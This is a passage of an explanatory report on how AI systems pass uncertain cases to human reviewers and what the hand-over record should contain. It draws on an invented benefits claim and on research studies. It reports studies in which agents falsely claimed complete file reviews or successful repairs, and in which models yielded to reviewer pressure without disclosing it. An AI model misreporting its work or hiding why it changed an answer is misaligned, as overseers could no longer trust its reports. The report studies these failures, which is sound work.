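The paper overstates the savings. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, it reports a cost of $38 with the second model, against $132 with the best simple measure and $127 for accepting every answer. But its formula credits each caught error twice, because it correctly leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost as well. If each caught error is counted once, the second model costs roughly $120 and the best simple measure more than $200. For most of the other models tested on texts, using the second model would have cost more than accepting every answer.

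The high cost of a review explains much of this. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, passing a case on is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, the second model was still clearly better than the best simple measure, catching roughly as many errors with 148 reviews instead of 331. At the invented agency, where a review costs 15 and an error costs 500, either method would easily save more than it cost.

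### Questions that have no answer

An operator may not need a second model if the language model itself declines questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or concern facts that may have changed since the model's training. Others do not make clear what the person wants or leave out information, such as a question that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

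The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

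Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had made the models more accurate. The models often invented information that was missing from the question. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

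The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but research from 2026 finds similar problems in newer ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 images, each paired with an instruction for a robot. GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort, and its smaller versions abstained about as often as the full model. The effect of reasoning effort may depend on what the training rewards, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

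Sadi and colleagues measured the effect of missing information more directly. They gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions, both in full and with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% for the complete versions to 52.0% for the incomplete ones.

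The wording of the answers gave little sign of which ones were wrong. Across complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions began by stating an assumption or mentioning that something was missing. In the invented claim, a system that behaved this way would refuse the claim without mentioning that it had chosen to trust the employer's return. These were short factual questions, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the percentages may differ for a benefits file.

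### Does scoring reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers test and train models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

Guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If a test scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even at 5%. If developers choose and train models to do well on such tests, they will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate the rankings. They argue that adding more tests for false statements would not be enough.

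One possible change is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p) × k, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). Guessing is then worthwhile above 50% with a one-point penalty and above 75% with a three-point penalty. A wrong answer would have to lose about eight points to make guessing worthwhile only above the invented agency's threshold of 89%. No single penalty would suit every user, because the right one depends on what errors and reviews cost.

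*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the premise about scoring by listing eight widely cited tests, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also points to a second cause of guessing, which is that the people whose ratings guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers. If so, training would still encourage models to guess even if every test changed its scoring.

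Kirichenko and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models cannot reason about uncertainty. They found that an instruction describing when to abstain helped, but doubted that it fixed the underlying problem. If a model cannot recognise an unresolved case, an agency needs an outside check, such as a second model. If the model recognises the case but answers anyway, better instructions or training may be enough.

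Some evidence suggests that models recognise more uncertainty than they report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues also observed models expressing doubt in their reasoning and then giving a definite answer. When they tested one model after each stage of its training, it abstained less often after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, as the incentive argument would predict. But that result comes from a single family of models, and none of these studies tested whether changing the scoring reduces guessing. The incentive also can't be the whole explanation, since Sadi and colleagues' models asked for clarification or declined a third of the time.

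Developers can also train a model directly to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to answer "I don't know" in a fixed format, which software can detect without a judge. The hand-over record would still need to include a reason for passing the case on.

### Do agents report what they left undone?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by opening files and running programs. When it meets an unresolved question partway through, it has to ask, make an assumption or stop. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which the model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand the customer to a person, but ordinary code limits how many questions it may ask and enforces the rules for handing over. The tests mostly measured whether the system found the right help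 article, so they provide little evidence of how well it chose between these options.

Researchers have measured agents' closing reports more thoroughly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing program or a collection of proofs, and to report the scope of their review. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line of it that appeared nowhere else.

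In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In these runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and disclosed it only about one time in five. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents increased the number of files read, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews still had misleading reports.

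An agency could face the same problem if it asked an agent to compare a year of payslips with the employer's returns. If the agent opened only nine of the 12 payslips but reported "income verified", a reviewer couldn't tell from the report that three were unchecked. The case might never reach a reviewer, because the report would give no reason to pass it on.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found similar faults in real programming work. They compared 435 randomly sampled reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database, but its code was discarding every instruction meant to create the tables. The user found out after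 restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Users had to send an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with such a claim.

The share of an agent's actions that its report mentions is a poor guide to the report's quality. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 sessions and found that reports mentioned only 9.4% of the agents' actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Listing every action would make the report as long as the log. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reviewer needs to know about any steps the agent skipped that could change the decision.

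Software can find many false claims if it has access to the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the log and a guide to common kinds of false claim. The model scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than it did with a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. An agency that keeps only the closing report could not run this check. Smyth and colleagues' main measure is simpler, because an ordinary program can list the files that an agent never opened.

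### When a reviewer disagrees without new evidence

Once a model hands a case to a reviewer, the two may discuss it, and the model may change its answer because the reviewer objects. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this with an invented audit. A model playing a senior associate estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model then received a message saying that one of four people thought its estimate was too high or too low: the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief. The message gave no further information.

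The study covered 12 settings, each a model at one level of reasoning, and 9,050 follow-up messages. In nine settings, the partner's objection changed the average estimate significantly more than a neutral request to confirm it did. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. The client's finance chief had much less influence. When he called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Adding a hint of a promotion or a job offer made the models yield less.

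The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its estimate in 75% of trials when the partner called it too high and in all trials when the partner called it too low. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 0% and 8%. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards a larger, more cautious reserve, while most of the others moved in whichever direction the partner wanted. In nearly all settings, the models' first estimates also changed substantially when management's explanation came with supporting documents, so a model that kept its estimate when given only an opinion could still respond to evidence.

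The cases had no defined correct answer, so Wang measured how far the estimates moved, not whether they became more accurate. A partner also has the authority to direct the work, so some deference may be appropriate. But an organisation may mistake the model's agreement for a second opinion. The models that changed their estimates usually worked out the new figure again from the case file, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the reviewer. Someone who read only the final explanation would usually not know that the reviewer had prompted the change.

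Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange. He also suggests, but did not test, telling the model to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence. In the invented benefit claim, a reviewer might write that the payslip looks right, and the model might then change its answer to "eligible" even though the two documents still conflict.

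## What should the reviewer be told about the case?

The hand-over record determines how much of the system's work the reviewer has to repeat. A good record lets the reviewer decide the case or take the next step towards deciding it. Three records for the claim with two incomes, invented like the claim itself, show how much information that requires.

### Three records for one claim

The thinnest record is a single line:

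> Claim 2207. Low confidence, please review.

The reviewer learns from this only that the system did not decide. The reviewer has to open the file, work out which condition is in doubt, find both income figures and notice that they are for the same month. A hurried reviewer might see 1,480 on the payslip and approve the claim without learning that the employer reported 1,840. "Low confidence" is also misleading because it suggests an illegible document or a borderline score, when in fact the system read both documents easily but the income figures in them differ.

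At the other extreme, the system could send everything it holds:

> The attachments for claim 2207 are the application form (64 fields), 11 scanned documents, 3 earlier claims, 24 monthly returns from the employer, the processing log (412 lines) and the model settings. There are six discrepancies: (1) the street name is abbreviated on the payslip; (2) the middle name is missing from the tenancy agreement; (3) the telephone number differs from the 2024 claim; (4) June income is either 1,480 or 1,840; (5) the employer's name is in capitals on the return; (6) the application form uses two date formats.

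The log is complete, but the conflict that prevents a decision is fourth in its list of six discrepancies. The reviewer has to work out that the other five don't matter, which the system could have established itself. The log does not help anyone decide whether the claimant qualifies, though it might help an engineer explain the software's behaviour.

A record that works is longer than one line but much shorter than the file:

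| Part of the record | Entry for claim 2207 |
|---|---|
| Question | Was the claimant's income for June below 1,600? The claimant meets every other condition. |
| Reason for passing | The payslip and the employer's return give different incomes for June, and the limit lies between them. |
| If the payslip is right | Income was 1,480, so the claimant is eligible. Source: payslip of 30 June, sent by the claimant (page 3). Against this: the employer reported a higher figure, and may have issued a later payslip. |
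| If the return is right | Income was 1,840, so the claimant is not eligible. Source: return filed by the employer on 5 July (page 17). Against this: the payslip shows a lower figure, and the employer can still correct the return until 31 July. |
| If both are right | The return may include 360 paid in June for work in May. Eligibility then depends on which month that pay counts towards. Nothing in the file confirms or excludes this. |
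| Checked | Both documents concern the same person, job and month. Both figures are pay before deductions. A second reading gave the same amounts. |
| Not checked | Nobody has contacted the employer. The file contains no bank statement. |
| What would settle it | An answer from the employer's payroll office (number on page 17), or the claimant's bank statement. The payslip implies a deposit of 1,210 after deductions. |
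| Deadline | 24 July. If nobody has decided by then, the claim goes to the team leader. The system will neither pay nor refuse it. |
| Full file | 38 pages, with both income figures marked. |

A reviewer could read this in a minute or two and then phone the employer. It leaves out the system's tentative answer because that could influence the reviewer's judgement.

### What each part is for

*The question* should be the one the system could not answer, in the rule's terms. Asking "Is this claimant eligible?" would make the reviewer recheck conditions the system has already confirmed. Asking "Is the payslip genuine?" would suggest fraud, although the employer may have typed the wrong figure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents handing over unfinished work include the original task word for word. In a benefits office, the equivalent is the regulation's wording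 about income, since a paraphrase could change what counts as income.

*The reason the system passed the case on* helps the agency choose a reviewer and helps the reviewer decide how to begin. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the benefit of human help depended on why a chat needed it. When a question was beyond the software's abilities, human workers could on average make up for its limits, although this took extra time. They were much less effective once the customer had become upset. These findings compare different kinds of chat, so they do not show that telling workers the reason improves the result. But a worker who knows the customer is upset can at least start differently from one who expects a technical question.

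The system should give the reviewer the source of each *competing reading* and the outcome it would lead to. The reviewer may trust a document from the claimant more or less than one from the employer, and the page number makes the figure easy to check. The outcomes show whether the conflict affects the decision.

The list should include any reading under which the documents do not conflict. In the invented claim, both figures would be right if the employer paid 360 in June for work done in May. If the record offered only a choice between the payslip and the return, the reviewer might suspect an error that nobody had made. If both figures were right, someone would have to interpret the rule instead of finding out which document was wrong.

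The record lists *the checks* the system has made so that the reviewer doesn't have to repeat them. An experienced officer who saw the figures 1,480 and 1,840 would probably first suspect that one was pay after deductions and the other pay before. The record shows that the system has ruled this out. It also lists what the system has not checked, because the reviewer might otherwise assume that somebody had already called the employer.

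Software often reports its own work incompletely. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents repair tasks that they could not finish without outside help, for example because they lacked permission to change a folder. The agents could file a ticket asking a person for help. The researchers checked each ticket for the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help it needed, and the condition under which work could resume.

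Chen and colleagues collected 3,149 tickets from eight models. The obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming were each fully described in at least 99.6% of the tickets. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of progress, including what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had tested. The ticket's design may partly explain this. Agents had to describe the obstacle, the evidence for it, their attempts to overcome it, the help they wanted and when work could resume, but the paper's description of the ticket mentions no separate entry for finished work. Chen and colleagues recommend explicitly asking for saved changes, unfinished work and test results. A benefits agency could likewise make "checked" and "not checked" compulsory entries.

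Overall, 74.1% of the tickets contained enough information for the recipient to act at once. Nearly all of the rest, which needed clarification, had an incomplete account of progress, though about three in ten tickets with an incomplete account were still good enough to act on. Models that frequently asked for help did not necessarily write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 filed a ticket in 82% of the runs that needed outside help, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of such runs, but 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient.

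These ratings came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, not from engineers who had to use the tickets. It was also one of the eight models under test, although the researchers hid which model had written each ticket. It was given only the task and the ticket, so it could judge whether the account of progress was complete but not whether it was true.

Telling the reviewer *what would settle the matter* gives them something to do as well as a description of the problem. In one ticket that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the agent asked for permission to write to a folder and said it would resume once that permission was restored. For the invented claim, the condition is a confirmed figure for June. Microsoft's design guidance lists, among the common faults of hand-overs, people not knowing how to take over from the system or what to do once they have.

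The record should still leave the choice of action to the reviewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises agents to label their proposed next steps as suggestions, not decisions. For example, a reviewer who knows the employer's payroll office rarely answers the phone can ask the claimant for a bank statement straight away.

The reviewer needs to know *the deadline* and what happens if it passes. Shahid and colleagues provide a format for short questions that an agent asks a person partway through a task. It contains the question, the permitted answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody responds. In their example, a company's chatbot asks the personnel department whether parental leave for adoption follows the same rules as leave for a birth. The permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "needs a case-by-case decision". If nobody replies by the deadline, the chatbot uses the case-by-case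 answer, which neither grants nor denies anyone leave.

A poor default for missed deadlines can do more harm than a poor explanation. With the invented costs used earlier (1,000 for a wrongful refusal and 300 for a wrongful payment), refusing the two-income claim is the more expensive choice. If the agency's system refused every claim whose deadline had passed, it would make the more expensive choice whenever reviewers fell behind. Sending the claim to a team leader avoids this only if they have time to read it. The deadline also has to leave time for the employer to reply. Microsoft's guidance lists signals that arrive too late as another common fault.

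### Which details belong in the record?

A detail is worth including if it could change the decision or the reviewer's next step. The abbreviated street name could do neither, so it can stay in the file. The payroll office's telephone number is worth including because it makes the next step quicker, even though it doesn't affect the claimant's eligibility.

Decision theory gives the first half of this test a numerical form:

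value of an item = expected cost of the best decision without it − expected cost of the best decision with it

If the reviewer had to decide the hypothetical claim immediately, paying it would be the cheaper choice, with an average cost of 150. If calling the employer would reveal the correct determination with certainty, the expected cost after the call would be zero. The call is therefore worth making if it and any delay cost less than 150 in total. A detail has no value for this decision if paying would remain the cheaper choice whatever the detail turned out to be.

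Applying the test to one detail at a time can remove too much. Suppose the file contained two weak clues against the payslip: its layout differs from that of earlier payslips, and a work rota shows more hours than the payslip does. Either clue alone would lower the probability of eligibility from 50% to 30%, and paying would still be cheaper than refusing, at 210 against 300. If the clues are independent, both together lower the probability to about 15.5%, and refusing becomes cheaper, at about 155 against 253. A system that tested each clue separately would leave both out, even though together they would change the decision.

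Some details belong in the record because they affect how urgent a case is, even if they have no bearing on the disputed fact. In one of Shahid and colleagues' scenarios, a caller reports a car accident and mentions having been on the way to a parent's funeral. The insurer's software marks the caller as vulnerable, so a senior handler must take the file within four hours, although the funeral does not affect the cost of the damage. At the benefits agency, an eviction notice could be a reason to call the employer today instead of next week, even though it would not show which income figure is right.

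The test requires designers to predict what would change a reviewer's decision, and they will sometimes be wrong. For example, a reviewer may know that a certain employer always reports overtime a month late, which makes the return for May important, though no general rule would have selected it. The record should therefore give easy access to the rest of the file.

### CHAP and BLINDSPOT

The CHAP protocol (Shahid and colleagues, 2026) and *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) divide this work differently. *BLINDSPOT* is a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse forbidden requests and carry out permitted ones during long interactions. Automated checks label most of the recorded interactions, and a human reviewer labels the rest, such as those where the language models acting as judges disagree or have low confidence.

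When an agent abstains under one of CHAP's categories, the coordinating software logs the abstention and opens a request to a suitable person or group. The organisation can then count abstentions by category, and a sudden rise might reveal a missing data source or an unclear policy. However, the protocol by design does not define how to label evidence, assumptions or gaps. For the invented claim, an agent could correctly declare "insufficient evidence" and still send the reviewer nothing about the two incomes, unless the agency had designed its own way to present that information.

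CHAP also has a message for handing work from one person to another at the end of a shift. It contains task summaries and statuses, the next action, anything blocking progress and the policies that apply. The example note covers three customer tickets: one needs no action until the customer replies, another is with the legal team, and the third has a draft reply that the next shift should not approve because it quotes an outdated shipping policy. The recipient can act on each ticket without reading the previous night's messages.

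BLINDSPOT specifies the content in much more detail. Its evidence packet omits most of the recorded interaction and gives the reviewer:

- the user's goal and the relevant policy
- the disputed part of the interaction, including what the agent did and what its tools returned
- the state of the system before and after, with the differences marked
- the results of the automated checks, including each judge's label and confidence
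- a summary of why the judges disagree

The reviewer then chooses one of five labels, cites the evidence for it, gives a brief reason and states how confident they are. They also answer separately whether the agent broke a policy and whether a refusal was justified, and can answer "unresolved" to either. This records doubt about one point that the overall label might hide.

For the invented claim, BLINDSPOT's packet would contain the income rule, both documents, the checks and the conflict between the figures. It would have no entry for a deadline or missing evidence. BLINDSPOT doesn't need these entries because its reviewers label interactions that have already ended. But a benefits reviewer can still obtain new evidence, and a claimant is waiting for the answer. An agency could use CHAP's categories to sort cases, a packet like BLINDSPOT's to present the evidence, and CHAP's format for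 deadlines and defaults.

Neither paper reports testing its design with reviewers. Shahid and colleagues list human factors and comparative studies as future work, and warn that structured review could overburden reviewers or encourage them to approve things mechanically. Asif and colleagues use the packet to label their benchmark, but do not compare reviewers who have it with reviewers who read the whole interaction.

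Other designs pass on far more. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes sending the full conversation, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task when it failed, so that the user never has to start again. A second agent adds a readable summary of what the first was trying to do and why it stopped. This suits a conversation with a customer, but is less suitable for a 38-page benefit file unless the summary also identifies the relevant pages.

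Commercial products vary in the same way. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole exchange in one email thread. According to the paper, these examples show that the products pass on information, but not whether the recipient understands it. The argument for a compact record therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what reviewers need, not on measurements of how they use one.

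### A risk score without a reason

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows what can happen when officials receive a flag with no explanation. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" in 2013 to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The official handling a case could not see what information the model had used to score it.

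A score of this kind marks an application as suspicious but does not show what is wrong with it. The official did not know which document to check and could not tell a serious discrepancy from a trivial one. Parents had a similar problem, because the authorities asked them for more evidence of their entitlement but often would not say which information seemed false or which evidence was missing. Officials therefore lacked one part of the hand-over record, the reason for passing the case, and parents lacked another, an account of what would settle it.

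The missing explanation also hid the model's improper use of citizenship. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. If the record had listed "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a high score, an official could at least have challenged it. Citizenship should not affect a decision about whether someone's paperwork is accurate, but reviewers should be told when the model has used it, because that should change what they do next.

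The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Amnesty International attributes this only partly to the model. It also describes harsh rules, under which a missing signature or late payment could lead to a demand for large repayments, and pressure on the authorities to recover enough money to pay for the anti-fraud operation. A clear record might have shown an official that a signature was missing, but it would not have changed the penalty. The case supports giving reviewers reasons, but it cannot show how many false accusations better records would have prevented.

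### Does a selective record steer the reviewer?

Anyone who chooses what goes into a record can influence the decision, even if every statement in it is true. A record that described the payslip in detail and mentioned the return in passing would favour payment, while one that opened with "employer reports income above limit" would favour refusal. The system might also omit a document it had wrongly classed as irrelevant, and the reviewer would have no reason to look for it.

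Sending the whole file can still influence the reviewer, because the documents come in some order and a tired reviewer may stop at the first one that seems to settle the question. In the invented claim, the payslip is on page 3 and the return is on page 17. A reviewer who stopped after a few pages would pay the claim, while one who started from the back might refuse it. A selective record can at least place the two figures side by side.

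The record should make it easy for the reviewer to see and check what the system selected. Each statement should link to the page it came from, and the full file should be available without a separate request. The record should include the evidence for and against each reading. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the system can vary which reading comes first, so that any effect of the order does not always favour the same outcome. The record should also list what the system did not check, so that the reviewer can see the limits of its analysis.

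When a record reads well, its errors are harder to notice than its omissions. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim a complete review after leaving files unread, so the software should build the list of checks from its log, and copy the income figures from the documents, instead of asking a language model to recall them. *Agentic Metacognition* recommends including a summary of the agent's reasoning, but this needs more caution because Wang found that models seldom mentioned the reviewer's objection when explaining a changed estimate. A statement such as "the two documents give different figures" is safer because the reviewer can confirm it without knowing how the software reasoned.

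Access to the full file helps only if reviewers use it, and a reviewer with a long queue may rely on the summary every time. An agency could test whether the record steers reviewers by giving each claim in a sample to two reviewers, one with the record and the file and the other with only the file. If their decisions differ, the agency can check whether the record left out or overemphasised something. Two reviewers may also disagree when they have the same material, so the agency should first measure how often that happens and treat only disagreement above that rate as a possible effect of the record.

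## Should the reviewer see the system's own tentative answer?

The record proposed for the invented two-income claim leaves out the system's tentative answer. Including it could help, because software that has processed thousands of claims may pick up a pattern that an officer would miss, and a reviewer who disagrees with the answer has a reason to look again. But a system usually passes a case on because it cannot support an answer well, so its answers are least reliable on these cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes software that looks for animals in photographs. The software was right on 97.8% of the photographs it would decide itself, but on only 57.7% of those it would pass on, where a coin toss would be right on about half.

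In the two-income claim, the tentative answer adds nothing. With the invented costs used earlier, the system would answer "eligible" because a wrongful payment costs less than a wrongful refusal. A reviewer who saw that answer might assume the system had evidence that the payslip is correct, when it has none.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, for example when an officer refuses an eligible claimant because the system suggested "not eligible". In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. This would happen if the system flagged the two incomes but not the claimant's move abroad, and the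 officer missed the move too.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. The software reduced errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without it. On these figures, software that is nearly always right prevents far more errors than it causes, but software that is right only half the time causes more than it prevents. A system's tentative answers on the cases it passes to reviewers may be closer to this lower accuracy.

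Professional training does not reliably protect people from being misled by a system's answer. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients, whom an AI had labelled as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. The labels were wrong, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each patient's outcome immediately, but still gave the drug to 89% of the "high" group and only 56% of the "low" group. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct rating for both was 50. Because they treated fewer patients in the "low" group, they probably saw fewer recoveries there, which would have seemed to confirm the label. The doctors knew nothing else about the patients, so at first they had little reason to doubt the label.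 But they got quicker and clearer feedback than a benefits officer, who may never learn that a decision was wrong.

A tentative answer may also discourage a reviewer from leaving a case open. In the two-income claim, the best response is to call the employer before deciding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions about details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. When the model's answer appeared unrequested, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%. When wrong answers cost participants money, showing the model's answer reduced the share from 39% to 7%.

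The AI also made people less accurate and more confident. In one of the experiments that did not pay for accuracy, people who could consult the AI answered 10% of the questions correctly, and their average confidence rating was 76. Those who could not consult it answered 28% correctly, with an average rating of 30. These were quiz questions with at most small sums at stake, and the advice was deliberately bad. A benefits officer has a procedure for requesting more evidence and may be more willing to use it.

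### Telling people only that the system could not decide

Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell people about a case that a model has passed to them. They asked 198 people, recruited online, to judge whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The photographs came from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, which often fire when no animal is there. The model would have passed all 80 to a human, and the researchers chose them so that its prediction was right for half. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

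Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, while showing them its prediction reduced it. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing and 61.9% when told only about the deferral. The paper's averages imply that they were right about 56% of the time when shown only the prediction and about 59% when given both. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who were told of the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

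The harm came from photographs the model got wrong. On these, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other three messages. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1.

Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people and the model tending to fail on the same photographs. Without a prediction, people were right on about 66% of the photographs that the model got right and about 51% of those it got wrong. So out of 100 judgements on the first kind, 34 were wrong and could be corrected, while out of 100 on the second kind, 51 were right and could be spoiled. The prediction corrected about 5 of the 34 and spoiled about 9 of the 51, or roughly one in six each time, so the difference does not mean that people found wrong predictions more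 convincing. People also followed the prediction more when they were unsure. It raised agreement with the model by 11.6 percentage points where their confidence was low and by 4.5 where it was high.

An agency could use two such measurements to decide whether to show tentative answers. If a right prediction always raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one always lowered it by 8.7, showing predictions would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right on more than 63% of passed cases (8.7 divided by the sum of 8.7 and 5.1). The software was right on 57.7% of the photographs it would have passed to reviewers, which is below that threshold.

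The notice may not help in an office as it did here. The participants did not know that the software would have passed on all 80 photographs, so they learned something new from the message. A benefits officer who receives only claims that the system passed on already knows that it did not decide them. For that officer, the closer comparison is between the notice alone and the notice with the prediction, and participants did about three percentage points worse when they also saw the prediction.

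Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will generalise to other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They gave the same test to two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the combined effects of the messages differed from those in the main group.

### Withholding one answer among several

Many cases involve several decisions, and a system may be able to make only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of these, and each calls for a different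 treatment.

Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant that the cause was likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the AI withheld some scores and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that a withheld score did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

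The main results concern only the decisions for which the AI's scores were nearly always wrong:

| Result | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing the wrong scores reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding them recovered five points and brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong scores. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the remaining drop in overall accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not. According to the paper, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one in respiratory failure.

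Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the scores still shown may have brought those diagnoses to mind more easily than the withheld one. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI withheld scores. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the change from baseline, but this order does not affect the comparison between the two groups who used the AI.

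The effects seemed to vary with training and experience. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. Withholding the scores recovered 13 of the 18 points for the first group and 2 of the 10 for physicians. Among clinicians who had not used such tools in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher when scores were withheld than when there was no AI. Among those who had used them, it was 2 points higher. The study was too small to test these differences formally. The clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with it may not explain why their results differed.

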